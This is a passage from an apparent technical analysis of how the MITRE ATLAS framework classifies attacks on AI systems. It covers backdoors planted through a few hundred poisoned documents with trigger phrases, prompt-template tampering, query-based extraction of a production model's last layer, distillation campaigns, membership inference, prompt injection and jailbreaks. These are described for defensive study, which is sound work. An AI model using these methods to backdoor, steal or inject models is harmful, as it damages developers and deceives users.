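To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. They also made a filter for explicit content flag a harmless picture in more than 90% of attempts. These attacks need no trigger, because the adversary chooses the picture in advance and doesn't have to alter it later. The domains for this attack would have cost $1,000 in total rather than $60, because the team had to choose ones that hosted images with suitable captions.

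The second method, frontrunning, targets datasets made from periodic copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before the site is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying process visited articles in a predictable order, so the team could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach an article. By comparing these estimates with how long past reversals took, they calculated that an adversary could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits and acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale.

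Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used split-view poisoning. They looked for domains in CC-3M and LAION-400M that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Six of the datasets have since added digital fingerprints of their images, which let users detect replacements.

### The 250-document study

Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set can make large models look harder to poison than they are. Earlier studies of language models assumed that an adversary controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below. If poisoning always required the same share, larger training sets would make models harder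 to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

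Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

They measured it with perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

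exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(w_t given w₁, …, w_{t−1})]

A model choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. The team gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were a small share of the training data, as the table shows.

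| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The linear example offers a partial explanation. If the trigger never appears in clean data, even many clean examples do little to cancel what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

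They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model, Pythia, switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more poisoned examples into each training batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

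Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model usually refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar phrase. The researchers also reproduced the effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the kind of access that ATLAS has no entry for.

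Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. The behaviours they tested were simple, and a more complex one, such as making an agent take harmful actions in a particular situation, might need more examples. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant in much larger models. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real adversary would have to get them past a developer's filters, which might well catch long runs of random tokens.

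Even so, the study changes how developers should assess the risk. An adversary who needs 250 documents does not have to control much of the web, and a larger training set gives them more places to put those documents.

### Changing the model directly

An adversary who can reach the model itself doesn't have to work through its training data. MITRE divides Manipulate AI Model into four sub-techniques:

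| Sub-technique | What the adversary changes |
|---|---|
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | The weights, by editing them or by interfering with training |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) | The structure, for example by adding or removing layers |
| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | The model file, by adding code that can run when someone loads it |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Templates and settings in the file that determine what text the model receives |

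The second sub-technique is the simplest way to build a backdoor. The adversary adds a small separate network that detects the trigger and then overrides the main network's answer. Gu and colleagues described this design but ruled it out for their attack, because the company in their scenario specifies the architecture and would notice an extra network. They had to hide the same behaviour in the weights instead. A company that downloads a complete model without inspecting its structure lacks that protection.

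MITRE added the fourth sub-technique in July 2026. Some file formats package a model's weights together with the template that turns a user's message into the model's input. An adversary who changes the template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation. The weights stay the same, so a company that checks only the weights would find nothing wrong.

The boundary between Poison AI Model and Training Data Poisoning is less clear. MITRE's description of Poison AI Model includes "training the model on poisoned data" but doesn't specify who does the training, so an analyst could file the 250-document attack under either entry. The natural way to separate the two is by who trains the model. Poison AI Model would then cover a malicious contractor training it on poisoned data, while Training Data Poisoning would cover a victim training it on data that someone else has tampered with.

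### How ATLAS files a poisoning attack

MITRE has turned the split-view research into a six-step case study. The researchers carried out only the harmless parts, so the case study describes some steps as things an adversary could do.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic and position |
|---|---|---|
| Download the dataset's list of addresses | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development (2) |
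| Buy expired domains on the list | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains | Resource Development (2) |
| Create poisoned replacements | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence (6) |
| Put them on the domains | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development (2) |
| Later downloads contain poisoned data | Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact (16) |
| Models trained on the data become unreliable | Erode AI Model Integrity | Impact (16) |

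None of the six steps belongs to AI Model Access or AI Attack Staging. The third step is also oddly classified as Persistence, which MITRE defines as keeping a foothold. At this point the adversary has only prepared some images on their own computer and has not published anything.

A backdoor adds further steps, because the adversary has to return with the trigger. Spread across the matrix, a complete attack looks like this:

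| Stage | Who acts | ATLAS entry | Tactic and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a poisoned dataset | Adversary | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Resource Development (2) |
| Bringing it into the company | Victim | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Initial Access (3) |
| Having poisoned examples in the training set | Neither | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Persistence (6) |
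| Training the model | Victim | No entry, unless the analyst uses Poison AI Model | none |
| Reaching the finished model | Adversary | Any suitable form of access | AI Model Access (4) |
| Adding the trigger to an input | Adversary | Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | AI Attack Staging (13) |
| Getting the wrong answer | Adversary | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Initial Access (3), Defense Evasion (8) or Impact (16) |

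MITRE limits Insert Backdoor Trigger to predictive AI, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover the trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues used on language models. The technique's description also refers readers only to Poison AI Model, although a trigger works the same way when the backdoor comes from poisoned data.

### Changes between releases

Training Data Poisoning and Manipulate AI Model both date from May 2021, but MITRE has since reorganised the entries around them. A copy of the data from about March 2025 lists Publish Poisoned Datasets as a separate technique, AML.T0019. By July 2026, MITRE had removed that number and made publishing a poisoned dataset a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which also covers models and tools for AI agents.

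The name of the central technique, AML.T0020, also changed. It was Poison Training Data in the March 2025 copy, and some descriptions in the July 2026 file still use that name. Both versions list compromise of the data supply chain under Initial Access.

The description of AI Attack Staging still mentions "poisoning the target model" and does not reflect these changes. MITRE last modified the description in April 2025, before it revised Training Data Poisoning in July 2026. MITRE's D3FEND page *AI Attack Staging* has the same wording.

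### Does the filing fit?

AI Attack Staging suits an adversary who knows the target and tailors the attack to it. Someone who poisons a public dataset may have no particular target. Carlini and colleagues assume an adversary who knows only the published list of addresses and tampers with the data before anyone downloads it. The models may not exist yet, and the adversary may never learn who trained them. Souly and colleagues likewise give the adversary control of some training data but no access to the model. Resource Development fits these attacks better than AI Attack Staging does, and AI Model Access matters only if the adversary later needs to present a trigger.

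Poisoned documents have no effect until the victim, not the adversary, trains a model on them. The ATLAS category for attacks that depend on the victim's actions is User Execution, which covers loading a harmful file or following a malicious link. Its sub-technique on unsafe AI artifacts covers models and the components packaged with them but doesn't mention datasets. The matrix therefore has no clear place for the training run, even though training turns harmless-looking data into a faulty model and is the victim's last chance to prevent the backdoor.

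Months may then pass before the adversary uses the trigger. In the table above, the positions run 2, 3, 6, 4, 13 and then 3, 8 or 16. Access to the model comes after Persistence here, although it comes before Persistence in the matrix when read from left to right. Different people can carry out the final steps, because anyone who learns the trigger can use it.

A good defence of MITRE's choice of Persistence is that the tactic records the effect that matters most. MITRE notes in its description of Training Data Poisoning that the behaviour may remain in the model after the poisoned data has gone, and the experiments support this. The backdoor in Gu's American network still reduced accuracy after the network was retrained on Swedish signs, and deleting 250 documents from a dataset would not change a model already trained on them. The choice is also consistent with the rest of the matrix, since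 MITRE files poisoned retrieval content and poisoned agent tools under Persistence too.

This defence works best for an intruder who is already inside a company. They might alter the training set so that the next version of the model contains a backdoor even if the company discovers the intrusion and changes every password, which is persistence in the ordinary sense. An outsider who poisons web data has no earlier access to preserve, because the backdoor is their first foothold.

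A technique may serve several tactics, as Manipulate AI Model does, so MITRE can also reply that no single column has to describe the whole attack. But listing a technique under several tactics helps only if analysts can tell which purpose applies, and two of MITRE's case studies suggest this is difficult.

In one case, a researcher showed that a public editing tool could insert false facts into Llama 2, an open-weight language model. MITRE records the change to the model as AI Attack Staging. In the other, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of them. Some of the stores contained AI models, and MITRE notes that an adversary could have altered the weights to cause errors. It records that change as Persistence. In both cases, the purpose of changing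 the weights is to make the model give wrong answers to its later users, and the descriptions do not explain why MITRE assigns different tactics.

Because a technique can be listed under several tactics, it is also harder to justify listing Training Data Poisoning under only one. MITRE could keep it under Persistence for intruders and add AI Attack Staging for adversaries who poison a particular company's data, for example by bribing someone at the firm that labels it. It could also add Resource Development for those who prepare poisoned data without a particular victim in mind. Analysts would then have to choose among three tactics, and the Manipulate AI Model cases suggest that they would need clearer guidance.

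## Copying a model or its training data through queries

Attackers can use queries to extract what a model's owner wants to keep private, either the model itself or facts about its training data. MITRE groups these attacks under Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024), a technique in the Exfiltration tactic, and divides them into Extract AI Model, Infer Training Data Membership and Invert AI Model. All three need only the access an ordinary customer has.

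*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals of model extraction, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does a task about as well as the target, while a faithful copy gives the same output as the target for every input, including its mistakes. Someone building a cheap rival product needs accuracy. Fidelity is more useful for finding the target's weaknesses offline, although a rough copy can be enough, as Papernot's team showed with a proxy that was 67% accurate.

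### Solving for a logistic regression

Adversaries can copy some simple models exactly. A logistic regression with d inputs has d weights and a constant b, and it returns the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging this gives

ln[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] = w·x + b

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone who sees p(x) can calculate. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to find all the unknowns, as long as no equation follows from the others. One suitable set is an input of all zeros, which gives b, followed by d inputs that each have a single 1 in a different position.

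Take the linear classifier from the earlier sections, with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.4), and add a constant of −0.2. Five queries recover it:

| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4502 | −0.2 | b = −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5744 | 0.3 | w₁ = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.6457 | 0.6 | w₃ = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
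| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.3543 | −0.6 | w₄ = −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 |

Florian Tramèr and colleagues described this equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They extracted models from two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, and devised a separate method for decision trees.

Rounding the probabilities is a better defence against some adversaries than others. With two decimal places, the five queries give weights of about (0.48, −0.29, 0.82, −0.42), which is still a good copy. With one decimal place, they give (0.41, −0.41, 0.41, −0.41) and a constant of 0. This copy would be too poor to use as a product. For example, it outputs "no" for the input (0, 1, 0.9, 0), where the original outputs "yes". But all four signs are right, and the sign-based attack on a linear proxy uses only the signs, so the copy would still be fully usable as a proxy.

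If the API returns only labels, the adversary can't solve the equations. Doubling every weight and the constant changes the probabilities but none of the labels, so many different models fit the same answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversary could still train a copy on the labels of carefully chosen inputs, though with less success.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their layers apply non-linear functions, so the equations for their parameters are no longer linear. Researchers have recovered some small networks almost exactly by changing the input very slightly and watching the output. According to Carlini and colleagues, this method doesn't carry over to language models because they are far larger, have more complicated components, and take whole tokens as input, which an attacker can't change slightly.

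### One layer of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues went after the last layer only, which is linear. A language model turns a prompt into h internal numbers, g(prompt), and multiplies them by a matrix W. The result is one score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W·g(prompt)

The model then converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

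This mismatch reveals h. Suppose h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens. Each prompt would produce a list of five scores, but once the adversary had two lists that weren't multiples of each other, every further list would be a weighted sum of those two. An adversary can therefore collect lists until new ones stop adding information, and count how many it took. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with an h of 2,048, the method was off by about one. On the smallest GPT-2 model, which has an h of 768, it gave 757, and the team found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

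The adversary can also use the same lists to recover W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. They can't fully determine from the outputs which version the provider uses, because W·G combined with internal numbers of G⁻¹·g(prompt) produces exactly the same scores as W combined with g(prompt).

No commercial API that the team knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough. If the adversary adds a large bias B to token i, that token joins the model's usual favourite, R, in the top five, and

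z_i − z_R = log p(i) − log p(R) − B

If the bias is 20 and token i's log-probability is then 17.5 above R's, token i's real score is 2.5 below R's. One query can measure four tokens this way, so measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

The team attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Value of h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
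|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The size is useful to a competitor because it often correlates with the model's total parameter count. The layer is a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it.

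They told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defenses they discuss include removing the bias feature, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that use both the bias and log-probabilities. Refusing the combination would make the attack about ten times more expensive but wouldn't stop it. With the bias alone, an adversary can keep adjusting a token's score until the token becomes the model's first choice, and the size of the adjustment shows where the score started. The team's most precise method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the method in the table.

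### Distillation of commercial models

People who copy large language models mostly leave the parameters alone and copy the behaviour. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". If the teacher answers prompt x with the tokens y₁, …, y_T, the developer adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

−Σ log p(y_t given x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}; θ)

summed over all the collected answers. The student can have any architecture. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the method itself is uncontroversial. The dispute is about developers who use another company's model as the teacher without permission. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as two names for this.

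In its February report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven companies and much larger volumes.

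| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
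| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

Between the two reports, Anthropic sent American lawmakers a letter about Alibaba. According to Lawfare, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added.

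OpenAI has also accused Chinese firms of wide-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese AI companies. The agencies name six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list (the sixth is StepFun), and say these companies have targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

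TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as calling the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian also pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry.

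That last point is true, and Anthropic agrees with it, but it doesn't address the charge of using fraudulent accounts. A better reason for caution is that most of the detailed evidence comes from one company with a commercial interest. Anthropic also used the February post to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The company describes the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check the records. The advisory makes the accusations more credible, though the American government also has a stake in the dispute.

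The volumes also don't measure how much the students improved. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Some of the activity differed from copying in the usual sense. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as a reward signal in training. Zhipu had Claude clean and filter training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Intermediaries had logged conversations between Claude and ordinary users and sold them, so SenseTime didn't have to query the model for that part of its training data.

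### Membership inference with shadow models

An adversary may care more about the training data than about the model. In membership inference, the adversary tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis.

The attack is possible because training often lowers a model's error more on its training examples than on similar examples outside the training set. A model may give the right answer with 99% confidence for a record it was trained on and 90% for one it wasn't. Adversaries can't see the target's training set, so it is hard for them to know how large a gap is normal.

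Shokri, Stronati and colleagues solved this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017) by building models whose training sets they did know:

1. **Data.** The adversary collects or synthesises records that resemble the target's training data.
2. **Shadow models.** They train several models for the same task as the target, each on a known part of these records.
3. **Labelled outputs.** They send each shadow model records from inside and outside its training set, and mark the resulting scores "in" or "out".
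4. **Attack model.** They train a classifier to tell the "in" scores from the "out" scores.
5. **Inference.** They query the target with the record they are interested in and give its scores to the attack model.

The median accuracy on retail purchase records was 94% against a model hosted by Google and 74% against one hosted by Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

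Some records are easy for any model, and high confidence on those proves little. Carlini, Chien and colleagues dealt with this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) by judging each record against its own history. They train many shadow models, some with the record and some without it, and convert each model's confidence p in the right answer to log-odds, φ = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The values of φ from the two groups form two roughly bell-shaped curves. The adversary then queries the target and calculates

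Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the bell curve with the given mean and variance. A large Λ means that the target behaves like a model trained on the record.

Suppose a hard record has a mean φ of 3 with training and 1 without, an easy record has means of 5.5 and 5, and every standard deviation is 1.

| Record | Target's confidence | φ | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 97.1% | 3.5 | e³ ≈ 20 |
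| Easy | 99.6% | 5.5 | e^0.125 ≈ 1.1 |

By the ratio, the evidence of membership is about 18 times stronger for the hard record than for the easy one. An adversary who looked only at confidence would pick the easy record as the likelier member, because the target is more confident about it.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues also objected to average accuracy as a measure of privacy. An attack that is certain about one record in a hundred and guesses the rest exposes some people completely, yet its average accuracy is only 50.5%. They recommend measuring how many members an attack finds while misidentifying very few non-members. They report that their attack was ten times as powerful as earlier ones by that measure.

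### Membership inference on large language models

Training shadow models is practical for a small classifier. For a large language model, each one requires another pretraining run, so most researchers have used signals that take less compute, such as whether the target assigns a passage unusually high probability. Duan, Suri and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that such attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Some apparent successes came from the choice of test passages. If the members all date from before a model's training cutoff and the non-members from after it, an attack can score well by detecting newer text.

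These results left open whether the models leaked little or the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained the shadow models needed for the likelihood-ratio attack and ran it on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack did better than guessing, so the models do leak some information, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5.

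A likely explanation is that a model in pretraining may see a document only once among billions of tokens, so leaving it out barely separates the curves. Text that appears many times is less protected, and the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning, where a company may train repeatedly on a small private dataset. The largest models in the 2025 study were also much smaller than today's commercial ones, and the same attack on those would cost an adversary far more. MITRE's "feasible" label for Infer Training Data Membership seems about right.

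### Model inversion

In model inversion, the adversary uses a model's output to infer something private about its input. Suppose the four features in the logistic example describe a patient, and the third is 1 if the patient carries a certain gene and 0 if not. The adversary knows that the other three features are 1, 0 and 0, and has seen the model's output for this patient, 0.75. They query the model with both values of the third feature. The model returns 0.57 for 0 and 0.75 for 1, so the patient carries the gene.

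For images, the adversary can search for the input x that maximises p_k(x), the score for class k. If each class is one person's face, the result may resemble the person in class k. If class k is "dog", the result looks at best like a typical dog, so the adversary learns nothing about any particular photograph.

MITRE's *Invert AI Model* entry describes the attack as reconstructing training data, which is too narrow to cover the gene example. The calculation works just as well for a patient who was never in the training set, because it uses a general relationship the model has learned. Removing a patient's record from the data therefore wouldn't prevent the harm.

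### One procedure under two entries

MITRE's entries for Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) and Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) differ only in why the adversary wants a copy of the model, and neither entry refers to the other.

The best argument for this arrangement is that tactics describe the attacker's purpose, and a single heading would hide a difference in purpose that affects what the victim should do next. If someone copies a bank's fraud detector, the bank should expect transactions altered to evade it. A company whose translation service has been copied should instead expect a cheaper competitor, and may want legal advice.

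But the victim often can't tell the adversary's purpose in time, and the adversary may not have chosen one or may want both. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a single extraction attack can reduce the provider's income, leak private training data, and make evasion easier. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) also describes model theft as a path to attacks that need white-box access.

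A defender can sometimes infer the purpose of the queries, as Anthropic did, but mainly from evidence beyond the individual prompts, any one of which could have come from a legitimate customer. Product development was the most likely aim given the volume of queries, their concentration on skills such as coding, and the links to companies that train competing models. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which someone rehearsing an attack on the old model would have had no reason to do. A company that sees 2,000 queries to an image classifier from an unknown account has much less evidence of their purpose.

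MITRE's definition of Exfiltration weakens the distinction further. It covers data stolen for its value as intellectual property "or for use in staging future operations". Copying a model to practise on it therefore fits both Exfiltration and AI Attack Staging.

The argument from purpose also doesn't justify writing two entries, only showing the procedure in two columns, as MITRE does with Manipulate AI Model. The two entries more likely exist because the numbering gives each sub-technique a single parent. Replication belongs with the other ways of obtaining a proxy, and extraction belongs with the other ways of drawing private information from an API, so a single entry would have to leave one of those groups. It is therefore reasonable to keep both, and a cross-reference would remove most of the confusion.

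MITRE lists the same procedure as two techniques, labeling extraction "realized" and replication, which is under AI Attack Staging, only "demonstrated". A security team that filters the matrix for techniques seen in real incidents will therefore find nothing about training a copy under AI Attack Staging, although adversaries have copied commercial models this way. The "demonstrated" label is defensible if it refers to the purpose, since stealing a product doesn't prove that anyone has used the copy to stage an attack. But readers who think the label measures whether the procedure works outside the laboratory will underestimate how well it works there.

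The choice of entry also changes how the same attack appears on the matrix. If an adversary copies a spam filter and then uses the copy to craft messages, an analyst who records the copying as replication places both steps in AI Attack Staging (position 13), while one who records it as extraction places the first step in Exfiltration (position 15) and the second back in AI Attack Staging.

MITRE has two descriptions of learning a copy of a model from its answers, but none of calculating one. An adversary who solves five equations to recover a logistic regression does not train a model. Carlini and colleagues recovered real parameters of a production model, but not the functional copy that Extract AI Model requires. An analyst could file their attack under the parent technique, but the difference between calculation and training matters to a provider, because removing an API feature can stop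 or slow the recovery of a layer, while distillation needs only the text that customers pay for. SenseTime's purchase of transcripts also fits Extract AI Model poorly, because the entry assumes that the adversary sends the queries.

### Preparation and theft in membership inference

MITRE files membership inference under Exfiltration, even though most of the work is training shadow models, which is preparation. This placement is less of a problem than the duplicate entries, because the adversary ultimately takes a private fact about someone in the training set, which fits a column for theft. MITRE also connects the preparation to AI Attack Staging by noting in the entry that an adversary could obtain a shadow model through Train Proxy via Replication. Together, the entries run from AI Model Access (4) to AI Attack Staging (13) to Exfiltration (15), the order in which an adversary would normally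 proceed.

The cross-reference is slightly inaccurate. Shadow models usually learn from similar records with known labels, not from the target's answers, so Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts is the closer match. The adversary also compares the target's behaviour with that of the shadow models, rather than attacking them or using them in place of the target as with other proxies. MITRE defines Create Proxy AI Model in terms of simulating full access to the target, which doesn't quite cover this use.

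The split between the two columns matters to defenders because an adversary who already has suitable data can train and query the shadow models on their own machines, then send the target a single query about each person. The victim's logs would contain little trace of the preparation, and the theft would look like a customer's request for an ordinary prediction.

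## Attacks on language models and agents

An attacker can often make a language model misbehave by writing to it in plain language, without the optimisation that most research attacks on classifiers use. Language models were not yet in wide use when MITRE launched ATLAS. Going by the creation dates in the data file, MITRE added entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks in October 2023 and for writing malicious prompts in March 2025. Cunningham and Dotter say a MITRE project begun in 2024 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and they name language models and agents as one area where coverage grew. MITRE put most of the new entries under tactics borrowed from ATT&CK, so preparing an attack on a language model now falls in a different part of the matrix from preparing an attack on a classifier.

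### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. An application such as an email assistant builds that sequence from several sources: the developer's standing instructions s (the system prompt), the user's request u, and any documents d that the application has looked up. The model then calculates the probability of each next token,

p(w_t given s, u, d, w₁, …, w_{t−1})

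Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to s. Prompt injection can still work because the model processes all three parts as tokens of the same kind, so an instruction in d can influence the answer much as one in u would.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or email that the application will later read, and the user is the victim. One planted page can affect everyone whose application retrieves it. MITRE lists a third form, Triggered, in which a user's action or an event such as an incoming email sets off the injection.

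The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Brodt and colleagues argue that the comparison understates the possible damage, because an injected prompt can use whatever tools and permissions the application has.

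A jailbreak makes a model do something that its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Attackers may use role-play, encode a request to disguise it, lead up to it over a long conversation, or automatically search for a prompt that works. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are often combined and often confused. An injected request to look up recent emails may not need a jailbreak, because email assistants do that routinely. A user who asks a chatbot for forbidden information needs a jailbreak but doesn't have to plant text anywhere.

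### Where ATLAS puts the preparation

MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or "enterprise", meaning ordinary computer systems. In the July 2026 file, Craft Adversarial Data has only the predictive AI label. Attacks on language models have their own entries, mostly under other tactics.

| What the attacker does | Against a classifier | Against a language model |
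|---|---|---|
| Writes or alters the input | Craft Adversarial Data: AI Attack Staging (13) | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065): Resource Development (2) |
| Writes content for the system to retrieve | No separate entry | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066): Resource Development (2) |
| Disguises the input | Usually part of Craft Adversarial Data | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068): Defense Evasion (8) |
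| Tests it | Verify Attack: AI Attack Staging (13) | Verify Attack, or part of LLM Prompt Crafting |
| Gets the model to act on it | Evade AI Model: Initial Access (3), Defense Evasion (8) or Impact (16) | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051): Execution (5); LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054): Privilege Escalation (7) or Defense Evasion (8) |

Two case studies involve malicious files altered so that an AI detector would call them harmless, but MITRE records the preparation under tactics 11 columns apart in the ATLAS matrix. In the first, researchers worked out which features a malware detector made by the security company Cylance treated as signs of a safe file, and added them to malware. MITRE records this as AI Attack Staging. In the second, a malicious program called Skynet contained a message to any language model that might analyse it. MITRE records the writing of that message as Resource Development.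 The message had no effect on the models that the security company Check Point tested.

One reason to treat prompts as a resource is that people share them. MITRE notes that the open-source community often publishes jailbreaks that work on whole classes of model, and an attacker can pick one up like any other tool. Another reason is that Resource Development comes just before Initial Access in the matrix, which suits an outsider who writes the prompt before reaching the victim. AI Attack Staging comes ten columns after Initial Access.

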